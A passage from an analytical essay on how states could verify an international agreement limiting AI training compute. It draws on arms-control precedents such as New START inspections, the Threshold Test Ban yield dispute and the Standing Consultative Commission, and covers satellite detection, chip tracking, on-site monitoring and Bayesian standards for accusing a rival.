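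Each side could also carry out 18 inspections a year, up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at places that held only undeployed ones. The inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after landing in the country, and the host then had to stop moving missiles there. At a missile base, the host told them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked a missile, the host's crew removed its nose cone, and the inspectors counted the warheads, which the crew had covered to hide their design.

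Random checks are good at finding widespread cheating but poor at finding a single hidden item. Suppose a tenth of a country's missiles carried more warheads than it had declared. Ten random checks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one missile in a hundred carried extra warheads, the chance would drop to about 10%. An undeclared missile at an unlisted base would not be in the sample.

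The register of computer clusters that Scher and colleagues propose would allow the same kind of check. A could pick a cluster from B's register at short notice and compare its serial numbers with the list. But the building in the invented case is not on the register, so A would need a right to visit undeclared places or evidence from outside.

### Why hosts keep inspectors out

Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to inspection is a trade-off between transparency and security. The access that lets one state confirm a rival's compliance may also show it how to defeat that rival in a war. If no amount of access satisfies the first state without endangering the second, they can't make a deal. States rarely object to inspection because of its cost.

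Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. For a deal without inspections, and leaving out a discount for payoffs that come later, the arming state will comply only if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, G is what the cheat gains if the programme succeeds, and k is the programme's cost. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, since either success or detection would end the reward, and the right side is its expected gain.

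A higher chance of detection can deter cheating. In an example with invented numbers, λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1, so the expected gain from cheating is 4. If satellites give the watcher a 20% chance of detecting the programme, the expected loss is 2.8 and the host is better off cheating. If inspectors raise that chance to 50%, the expected loss is 5.5 and the host is better off complying. But the inspectors may also learn where the host is vulnerable, which improves the watcher's prospects in a conflict and gives the watcher less reason to keep the deal.

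The best evidence that states may refuse inspections because they threaten their security comes from Iraq in the 1990s. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors at his palaces and at the offices of his Special Security Office because he was afraid of being overthrown, but many American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting plots against him. In captured recordings of his meetings, officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not posed this danger, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse them, and the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war. The claim about the war is hard to establish, because Washington had other motives for removing Saddam.

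The INF Treaty also supports the theory. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not tolerate Soviet officials in its own sensitive factories. An agreement became possible only after both sides had narrowed the inspections. However, the model assumes that a state watching for cheating sometimes misses it but never suspects an innocent state, while real intelligence agencies make both mistakes.

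AI looks hard to inspect. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that cooperation becomes harder when inspectors can't easily distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is widely used in both the armed forces and the civilian economy. The first problem means that inspectors need more intrusive access, and the second means that this access exposes more information. AI chips have both problems, since the same cluster may serve a bank, a hospital and an air force.

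Theft is also easier than it was at Votkinsk. A Soviet inspector who saw an American rocket motor still could not build one, but anyone who copies an AI model's weights has the whole product. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone.

Managed access is a partial answer. The host limits what inspectors can see but still lets them see enough to answer their question. The covers on New START's warheads are an example, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host shroud equipment and log off computers during an inspection. In B's building, the inspectors could leave their devices outside, then count the chips and read the serial numbers and electricity meter while every screen was off.

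Managed access would show whether B had an undeclared cluster, but not what the cluster had been used for. It may be enough to verify a rule about hardware, which is another reason for A and B to adopt one. To verify a rule about training runs, A would need evidence about the computation itself, which is what B most wants to protect.

### Finding a data centre from outside

An AI data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it is hard to hide. The research institute Epoch AI identifies data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Images taken over time also show when builders clear the land and put on the roof.

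According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. This assumes about one kilowatt per chip, slightly less than the figure behind the earlier estimate of 7,000 chips for B's building. A facility of that size typically needs tall cooling towers or a large chiller plant, though the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers beside a small building are suspicious because only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings.

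A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or supermarket's. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

The 10-megawatt figure rests on one open study of a program by Joshua Clymer for recognising data centres. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. The study therefore doesn't show whether facilities between 3.2 and 10 megawatts can be detected. An intelligence agency with better images and intercepted communications may do considerably better.

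Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could completely rule out a deliberately hidden facility of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They stress that the evidence on concealment is thin.

Under the earlier assumptions, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^25 operations in about 290 days, so B could break its rule with A at a site small enough that satellites would probably miss it. Ten such sites working together could finish in a month if the slow connections between them didn't reduce efficiency.

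Electricity records might help a state detect its rival's AI clusters, which tend to draw a large, steady load day and night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories do too. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. The state would also need its rival's electricity companies to hand over the records.

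Public information is a good source on data centres that their owners publicise, but the owner of a secret cluster would not post about it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI estimated how many chips were running at Colossus 2, an xAI data centre in Memphis, by combining what it could see of the gas turbines and batteries with posts by Elon Musk.

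Tracking AI chips may be easier than looking for the data centres that house them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour this approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, because developers can spread training across many sites, while nearly all advanced chips pass through a few companies. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of them, and only three firms supply the high-speed memory they need. An agreement could therefore track each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

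Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. If those chips matched the H100, they could fill about 140 buildings like B's. Most of them probably belong to small, harmless owners, but a tracking system that began today would not account for them.

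### Monitoring a declared data centre

Even if B declares the building and admits inspectors, A still has to learn whether the chips carried out a forbidden run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources of evidence, three technical and three based on people. The table covers the main on-site methods that they and others propose.

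| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips there are and whether any leave | Usable now, with access |
| Security features in chips | Which code a chip runs, or where the chip is | Basic versions on sale; not secure enough against a determined state |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Samples of a chip's memory | Proposed; years of development |
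| Network taps | Fingerprints of the data passing through cables | Designed but not built |
| Power sensors | Whether a chip's activity matches the declared work | Tested on single chips |
| Rerunning sampled work | Whether a declared job produces the claimed result | Needs a computer cluster that both sides trust |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What employees know | Usable now; effectiveness uncertain |

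Some current chips can sign a statement about the code they are running, using a secret key stored in the hardware. Chips could also help to prove their location by replying to servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. But the country being checked has the chip and can spend months trying to extract the key. If it succeeds, it can copy the key to another machine and have that machine answer for the chip.

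Power sensors stay outside the chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He gave a program recordings of only the permitted work (idling and answering queries) and had it flag anything that looked different. This avoids a weakness of programs that learn to recognise AI training from examples, which can miss disguises they have not seen. Kimpson reports that in earlier studies their detection rate fell as low as 43% against some of these disguises.

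The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work.

However, the inspector has to record the permitted work on the host's own chips, and the host can contaminate the recording. The program used about 28 minutes of the recording to decide how unusual a signal must be to trigger an alarm. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to that portion, the program stopped detecting one kind of hidden training altogether. It still caught undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with an ordinary training run would have thought it worked. The experiment used one chip and a very small model, and nobody adjusted the disguises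 to beat the program. Monitoring 10,000 chips whose owner wants to cheat would be much harder.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a network tap on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The tap calculates a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the contents. The side being checked keeps the data, and its rival receives the hashes. The rival later picks some hashes at random, and the side being checked must send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it and reruns the work without showing it to the rival.

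A wouldn't have to check every record. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one, however much traffic there is.

If B trains a secret model inside the building, these taps are meant to stop B from getting the results out unnoticed. They would not prevent the training itself, and they require guards or cameras to make sure that nobody lays another cable or walks out with a drive. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

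Inspectors can check a rival's account of how it used its chips by rerunning some of the work. The rival lists every job, and inspectors repeat a random part of some of them to see whether they get the claimed result. They can then add up the chip time that the honestly reported jobs needed and work out whether enough was left over for a forbidden run.

To rule out a breach, inspectors have to account for nearly all of a cluster's computing time. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 290,000 chip-days on H100s at 40% of peak speed. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 3.65 million chip-days in a year, so the run would use only 8% of them, and inspectors would have to account for more than 92%. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for more than 99%. Repeating a job to check it is also difficult, because the same calculation on AI chips doesn't always give exactly the same numbers, and a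 cheat could hide information in the differences.

A simpler method is to limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text for customers but not the much larger amount of data that chips exchange when they train a big model together. Inspectors would then check the cables instead of the computation. This would suit a data centre that B says it uses only to answer questions, but it would also prevent B from training models there, even if B declared the training.

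People may reveal violations that monitoring instruments miss. A large secret training run needs engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom might tell an inspector about it or report it through a protected channel. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively ready to use but are unsure how well they would work, because much depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A government can keep even a large project secret by punishing informants' families. An agreement could let inspectors interview staff abroad, with their relatives also out of the country, but few governments would accept that.

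In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they examined needed years of research, and that physical access could often replace the missing technology. Work by Kimpson and by Cankaya and colleagues has made progress on parts of the problem. Still, if A and B signed their agreement tomorrow, they would depend mainly on inspectors, cameras and employees willing to talk.

### Who builds the equipment

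If A builds the monitoring device for B's data centre, B may fear that it copies models or customers' data, but if B builds it, A may fear that it reports whatever B wants. The chips themselves can also raise suspicion, so it would be hard to persuade China to accept a monitoring function inside an American one. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, which the company had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

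The two sides could agree on a design, publish it and choose the supplier together. They would still need to check that the delivered device matched the design, and random selection helps. Suppose B supplies ten supposedly identical sensors. A picks one at random to install and takes the other nine apart. If B has tampered with one sensor, there is a one-in-ten chance that A will install it. If B has tampered with two or more, A will take apart at least one of them. B can do the same with devices that A supplies.

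The procedure works only if taking a device apart would reveal the tampering, which may not be the case for processors. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of chip-checking methods that found no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. For example, an attacker can change the chemical treatment of a few transistors without altering the visible layout.

Their network tap is meant to avoid this problem by having no processor that both sides must trust. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, sends a copy of the outgoing hashes to B, so B can check that A receives only what they agreed. When the device needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them through a procedure that works like a coin flip, so neither can choose the result. Each side then has to trust only its own electronics and some fairly simple optics.

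CargoScan suggests that such disputes can be resolved, but it only had to show the outline of an object in a railcar, and engineers from both sides could understand how it worked. A device that handles all of an AI company's traffic would be harder to explain and would need frequent updates, each of which could introduce a back door. Negotiators should therefore prefer the simplest instrument that provides the information they need. If both governments trust an electricity meter, it may be more useful than a sophisticated monitor that only one of them trusts.

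### Evidence that its owner cannot show

Much of what a state knows about its rival will come from spies, intercepted messages and secret satellites. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence among their six sources of evidence because governments already have it and can often use it without the rival's consent. They note, however, that third parties find it harder to verify. A state may therefore be certain that its rival cheated but unable to persuade anyone else.

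Publishing evidence can reveal how it was gathered. If A releases an intercepted call, B learns which line is insecure and stops using it. If only four people knew about the training run that A exposes, B can narrow its search for the source to those four. Coe and Vaynman call this a disclosure dilemma: revealing that a state has cheated may weaken the accuser's ability to detect cheating later. It may also weaken other states' reasons to comply, since they learn that another state is getting away with cheating.

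In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, but it did not publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. Russia denied the charge and complained that Washington had not provided proof. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so American officials relied on intelligence.

In November 2018, the Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, gave a fuller explanation, saying that Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher at distances well over 500 kilometres and from a mobile launcher at distances below 500. Either test might have looked lawful alone, but together they allowed Russia to develop a banned mobile missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records that President Trump had by then announced that the United States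 would withdraw. Coats described the tests but did not give outsiders the underlying data to check his account.

A can use a secret without publishing it. It can brief allies privately, though they may have to trust A on the most important parts. It can also use secret intelligence to decide where to look for evidence that it can share. If an engineer in B tells A's intelligence service that the run took place in the first week of April, A can ask B for the building's electricity records from March to May. Asking only about April would reveal how much A knew, and might get the engineer killed.

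## How much evidence is enough to accuse

State A may have satellite pictures, electricity records and a tip from an engineer, and still have no proof that state B carried out a secret training run. If A waits for certainty, it will probably never accuse anyone, but if it accuses B after the first odd reading, it may well accuse an innocent state. A can use probability theory to work out how suspicious to be after each piece of evidence. It must also decide how much suspicion justifies an accusation, which depends on how much harm a false accusation or a missed breach would do.

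### What one signal is worth

Suppose A's analysts start with a prior, or initial estimate, of 5% that the building houses an undeclared run above 10^25 operations. They then study the building's heat with a method that raises an alarm for 90% of buildings with such a run and 10% of buildings without one. (These figures are invented.) The method raises an alarm for this building.

With a 5% prior, an alarm means that B is 32% likely to be guilty, not 90%. Out of 200 buildings like this one, ten would contain a secret run and 190 wouldn't. The method would raise an alarm for nine of the ten and for 19 of the 190, so only nine of the 28 alarms would be correct.

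The general formula is Bayes' rule:

P(breach, given an alarm) = p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the prior, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

Now suppose A also uses a different method with the same error rates. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, the second one raises an alarm for an average of 8.1 of the nine guilty buildings and 1.9 of the 19 innocent ones. A second alarm therefore raises the chance that B is guilty to 81%. If the second method raises no alarm, the chance falls back to 5%.

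This calculation fails if the signals share a source. Suppose the second report comes from an ally that seems to have reached its own conclusion but relied on A's pictures. The report then adds no evidence, and the chance of guilt is still 32%. If there is a 50% chance that the ally relied on A's pictures, the chance of guilt is about 45%.

Two different instruments can also be wrong for the same reason. A heat sensor and an electricity meter might both mistake a cryptocurrency mine for an AI data centre. A would learn more from evidence that distinguishes between the two, such as a record of AI chip deliveries.

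### Searching a whole country

False alarms become a bigger problem when A checks many places. If A checks 1,000 lawful sites with a method that has a 1% false-alarm rate, it should expect about ten false alarms. If there is also one secret site, and the method has a 90% chance of detecting it, any given alarm has only about an 8% chance of coming from that site.

A worldwide search could realistically involve a thousand sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it misses many Chinese sites and companies' private ones. For data centres above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, so a 1% error rate would produce 100 to 300 false alarms.

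Monitoring inside a declared data centre has the same problem. Kimpson reported one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. That is too little data to establish a rate, but if it were typical, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. A would need to combine readings from many chips before treating any of them as suspicious.

An alarm from a broad search should therefore lead to a closer look, not an accusation. An alarm about a building that A already had a specific reason to suspect deserves more weight, because a breach there was already more likely before the alarm.

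Two honest analysts may disagree about the prior. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, compares the problem to finding marks on a frozen river that nobody is supposed to cross. The marks probably have another cause if the ice is thin, the water is deep and there is nothing worth having on the other side. They look more like footprints if the ice is thick and there is treasure on the far bank. An analyst who thinks B has little to gain from a secret run might put the chance of one at 1% before any alarm, and would be only 45% sure after two independent alarms. An analyst who starts at 20% would be 69% sure after the first.

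### When to accuse

A can make two mistakes. It can accuse B when B is innocent, at a cost C(false), or say nothing when B is guilty, at a cost C(miss). If p is now the chance that B is guilty in light of all the evidence, accusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false), and silence has an expected cost of p × C(miss). A should accuse when silence would cost more, which means when:

p > C(false) / [C(false) + C(miss)]

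Suppose A thinks missing a breach would be four times as bad as making a false accusation. It should then accuse when the probability of a breach exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A neutral state that considers the two mistakes equally bad would wait for 50%. B, which would suffer from a false accusation, might reverse A's ratio and ask for 80%.

| Who decides | Cost of a miss : cost of a false accusation | Accuses above | After one alarm (32%) | After two independent alarms (81%) |
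|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 : 1 | 20% | Accuse | Accuse |
| Neutral state | 1 : 1 | 50% | Wait | Accuse |
| B's preferred standard | 1 : 4 | 80% | Wait | Accuse |

After one alarm, A would accuse B and the neutral state would object, even though they agree on all the evidence and neither is lying. They disagree about whether a false accusation or a missed breach is worse, so more data might lead them to agree, but arguing about the existing data would not.

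The formula is hard to use because nobody knows how much harm a missed secret training run would do, and the harm from a false accusation includes lost credibility, exposed intelligence sources and possible retaliation. It does show why an agreement should set different standards of evidence for different steps. A needless question does much less harm than a needless sanction, so A should need less evidence to ask a question than to impose a sanction.

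### The Threshold Test Ban dispute

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate did not consent to the treaty until 1990, but both governments said they were keeping to the limit in the meantime. Because nobody can predict a bomb's yield exactly, the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them.

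An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, and American seismologists measured those waves at stations outside the Soviet Union. They then estimated the yield from a formula of this form:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site

The seismologists had worked out the constants A and B in this formula from American explosions in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a wave's energy. Under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, the rock is cold and solid and transmits the energy well, so a bomb there produces a stronger signal abroad than the same bomb in Nevada. The Americans had seen in 1965 how large this effect could be, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

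Soon after the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers unanimously accepted that the estimates needed a correction for geology. But they chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested, to make sure they didn't underestimate Soviet tests, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993).

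The reviewers' caution makes sense for someone who fears a missed breach much more than a false accusation. But they built it into the measurement, so an official who later read that a test had measured 170 kilotons couldn't tell how much of the figure came from caution. If the official was cautious too, the same fear influenced the decision twice. Analysts should report their best estimate and its uncertainty, and whoever decides whether to accuse should weigh the two possible mistakes.

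From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, instead treated Soviet violations as a fact and complained that the treaty had no guarantees of verification.

The Office of Technology Assessment came to a different conclusion in May 1988. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about the same number also appeared to exceed the limit. A country that tests right at the limit should expect about half its tests to measure slightly above it. The office calculated that if the Soviets had tested 20 bombs at exactly 150 kilotons, there was a 92% chance that at least one would have measured 225 kilotons or more.

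That calculation used the official uncertainty, a "factor of two", which means that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test had less than a 1-in-40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and the chance that two such tests would both do so was about 1 in 1,600. But Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 might, "with 95 percent probability", have been as large as 300, which made it sound as though the Soviets could easily test at twice the limit.

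These odds assume that the errors are random. An incorrect allowance for geology would affect every test at a site in the same direction, so a hundred readings could all be wrong. Combining three independent methods, each with a factor-of-two uncertainty, reduces the random uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5 but doesn't remove this shared error. To correct it, the two countries needed to set off explosions of known size at each other's sites, or measure some independently, and compare the results with the seismic readings.

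In June 1988, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also mistook uncertainty about compliance for evidence of a violation. Asked to explain the charge of likely violation, he said that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". An instrument's imprecision is not evidence of guilt. By Bayes' rule, a reading that is equally likely whether a state is innocent or guilty should leave the prior probability of guilt unchanged.

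The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic estimates with CORRTEX, which used an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. Officials said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismology could do about as well at a calibrated site, without foreign technicians attending every test.

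The two governments tried both methods in a joint experiment later in 1988. Several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the Americans measure one of their own tests with CORRTEX. The CORRTEX measurement was 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. The State Department announced that the test was "in conformity" with the treaty, and the chief American negotiator said that the yield had clearly been below the threshold. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic instruments had measured 140 kilotons.

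The Americans were probably right about their own test. They knew the bomb's design, and a reading of 163 is well within a factor of 1.3 of a lawful yield. But they were far more willing to allow for error in that reading than they had been with readings of Soviet tests. In 1990 the Bush administration softened the charge, saying only that "past evidence suggested" that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The two presidents signed new verification rules that June, and the Senate approved the treaty in September.

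Much of the published case for Soviet innocence comes from a small group of people. Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had arranged its own seismic monitoring with Soviet scientists. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed the accusations on a failure to account for geology, but Evernden took part in the Office's workshops. The most persuasive support comes from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, whose statistical study found Soviet tests consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. The laboratory designed American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to clear the Soviets.

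A later review, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), found no clear violation of any of the nuclear test bans. The measurements were too imprecise to rule out that a few Soviet tests went slightly over 150 kilotons, but they did not justify calling violations "likely".

A and B could have the same dispute over the share of peak speed that chips achieve. If A works out its formula from its own data centres, and B's software is less efficient, A will overestimate the size of every run in B. A and B could correct the error by calibrating the formula against a few declared runs of known size, carried out in each other's presence. More satellite pictures wouldn't correct it.

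Countries could also agree on how far above a limit a reading must be before they treat it as a violation. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Police don't fine a driver whose radar reading is 58.7, but they do at 65. Similarly, it suggested, a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons would justify concluding that a violation had probably occurred. A country that tested at 180 kilotons would still risk being accused, because random error might push the reading well over 200.

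### Adequate and effective verification

No monitoring catches everything, so governments have had to decide how much undetected cheating they can accept. Krass argues in *Conclusion* that there is no general answer to how much verification is enough. American officials in the 1970s asked for "adequate" verification. The Reagan administration replaced this with "effective" verification, a stricter standard that emphasized on-site inspection more, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*.

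The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, given by the agency's deputy director during the debate on the INF Treaty, explains that the United States considered verification "effective" if it could detect militarily significant breaches of the limits in time to respond. Smaller breaches could go undetected without defeating the treaty's purpose.

The Nixon and Ford administrations had reasoned similarly about nuclear tests. They accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty in yield estimates because monitors would notice a long series of oversized tests, and a single test that escaped notice would give the Soviets little advantage. In the 1980s American officials began to demand a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that CORRTEX, a method of measuring yield at the test site, was supposed to achieve the same figure, and that many people suspected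 officials had taken it from there. The office objected that the standard should depend on the danger of undetected cheating, not on the equipment a government prefers.

It is hard to judge how significant a breach of an AI agreement is. A training run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations breaks the 10^25 limit agreed between A and B, but it probably produces a model much like one trained at the limit. A run of a hundred times the limit could matter a great deal. So A could tolerate some uncertainty about runs near the limit if it were confident of detecting much larger ones.

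A standard of proof that seems fair to everyone may produce a verdict too late to stop a breach, and AI training leaves less time to act than a missile test does. A country that tests a banned missile still has to build and deploy it, which usually takes years. B's suspected run would take six weeks, and B could copy the finished model to other sites within hours. Suppose A gets one independent alarm a month. It would pass its own 20% threshold after 30 days, with 12 days of the run left. A neutral state that waited for 50% would need the second alarm, which would come on day 60, more than two weeks after the model was finished.

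### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests, partly because they couldn't settle how much uncertainty to accept. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviets suspected the inspectors would be spies.

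In 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in 1961. On 19 December 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that he would accept inspections, but no more than two or three. By February 1963 the Americans had lowered their proposal to seven.

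Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and War on the Rocks points out that neither came from a seismologist. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that even Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued at the time that by asking for only seven, Washington had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed very few.

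The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect explosions without inspections, but left out underground tests. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* credits this exclusion with making a quick agreement possible. It also let both sides keep testing underground for decades.

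### Why inspectors should be unpredictable

Game theorists study this kind of problem with models called inspection games, in which one player decides whether to cheat and the other decides when to check. If the inspector visits only on Mondays, the host can cheat the rest of the week. Constant inspection would stop the cheating, but it would be expensive and intrusive, and if the host always complied, the inspector would be tempted to cut back. The inspector does better to visit at random, just often enough that cheating isn't worth the risk.

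How often that is depends on the stakes. Let G be what the host gains if it cheats and gets away with it, L what it loses if it is caught, and c the chance of being caught. Cheating doesn't pay when:

c > G / (G + L)

If the host would lose nine times as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating, a 10% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. If the loss equals the gain, the chance must exceed 50%. Weak penalties therefore require much more inspection.

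The same formula helps explain the argument over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. Suppose there were 50 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors picked among them at random. Seven inspections would give a secret test a 14% chance of a visit, and three would give it 6%. If inspectors always recognised a test site, seven inspections would be enough to deter a state that would cheat at any risk below 10%, but three would not. If the loss from being caught were 19 times the gain, a 5% risk would be enough, so either quota would deter the state. Two governments could therefore agree about the tremors but want different quotas because they disagreed about how much the Soviets feared exposure. In practice, inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious tremors first, which would have raised the chance of catching a test.

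For AI, inspectors also have to arrive at the right time. If they visit a registered data centre once a year on a random day, they have about an 11.5% chance of arriving during a six-week run. That would be just enough to deter a host that would be deterred by a 10% chance of being caught. If chips were twice as fast, the run would take three weeks and the chance would fall below 6%. Records that the host cannot alter would help more than extra visits, because inspectors could use them to discover the run after it ended.

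## Raising a suspicion with the other side

A now has to put its suspicion to B. It will probably start with a private question, which does little harm if B is innocent. If A isn't satisfied with the answer, it can take several more steps before declaring B in breach.

### From a question to a statement

A's ambassador might ask B's foreign ministry what the unlisted building is for. If B replies that it is a cryptocurrency mine, A can then make a formal request for clarification, naming the rule it suspects B of breaking and the evidence it wants to see, such as records of chip deliveries and three months of electricity bills. B can ignore an ambassador's question for months, but an agreement can require it to answer a formal request by a deadline.

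If B's answer leaves doubts, the two governments can take the matter to their joint commission, where engineers from both sides go through the records together. B may also exhibit the equipment or invite A's officials to visit. (A right to visit without an invitation is much harder to negotiate.)

These talks end in an agreed statement or in deadlock. In an agreed statement, B might say that the building holds 7,000 chips used only to answer customers' questions and promise to add the building to the register, while A says that it considers the matter closed. Neither has to admit that it was wrong. In a deadlock, A still suspects a breach, B still denies it, and each acts on its own opinion.

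### The Standing Consultative Commission

In December 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission to handle such questions about their first arms agreements, known together as SALT I. These were the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Under the two governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972), each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and whatever staff it needed. The commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session.

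The regulations that the Standing Consultative Commission adopted in May 1973 contain no rule on voting. The Commission had only two delegations, so every result needed the consent of both. The commissioners took turns presiding, told each other in advance, when they could, what they wanted to discuss, and wrote to each other between sessions.

In September 1979 the American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, and his predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, described this work to senators in a closed session. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) contains the declassified transcript and a State Department report on how each dispute ended. Graybeal listed eight questions the Americans had raised. The Soviets had raised several too, though he considered only one of them legitimate.

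While the Americans were strengthening their missile silos, they covered them with prefabricated shelters of about 250 square metres each. The Soviets complained that the shelters hid the silos from satellites. The Americans replied that the shelters were only meant to keep out the weather, but in 1977 they cut the shelters' size by almost half, and in May 1979 they stopped using them. In SALT II, both sides then agreed not to use shelters that impeded verification.

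The most delicate American question was about the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system. In 1973 and 1974 the Americans saw signs that its radar was tracking long-range missiles in flight, and the ABM Treaty banned testing such radars "in an ABM mode". The Soviets denied testing it that way, but a short time later the activity stopped, as the Americans had wanted. The commission never established whether it had been a breach.

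The State Department's report describes several other cases:

| Question | Raised by | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
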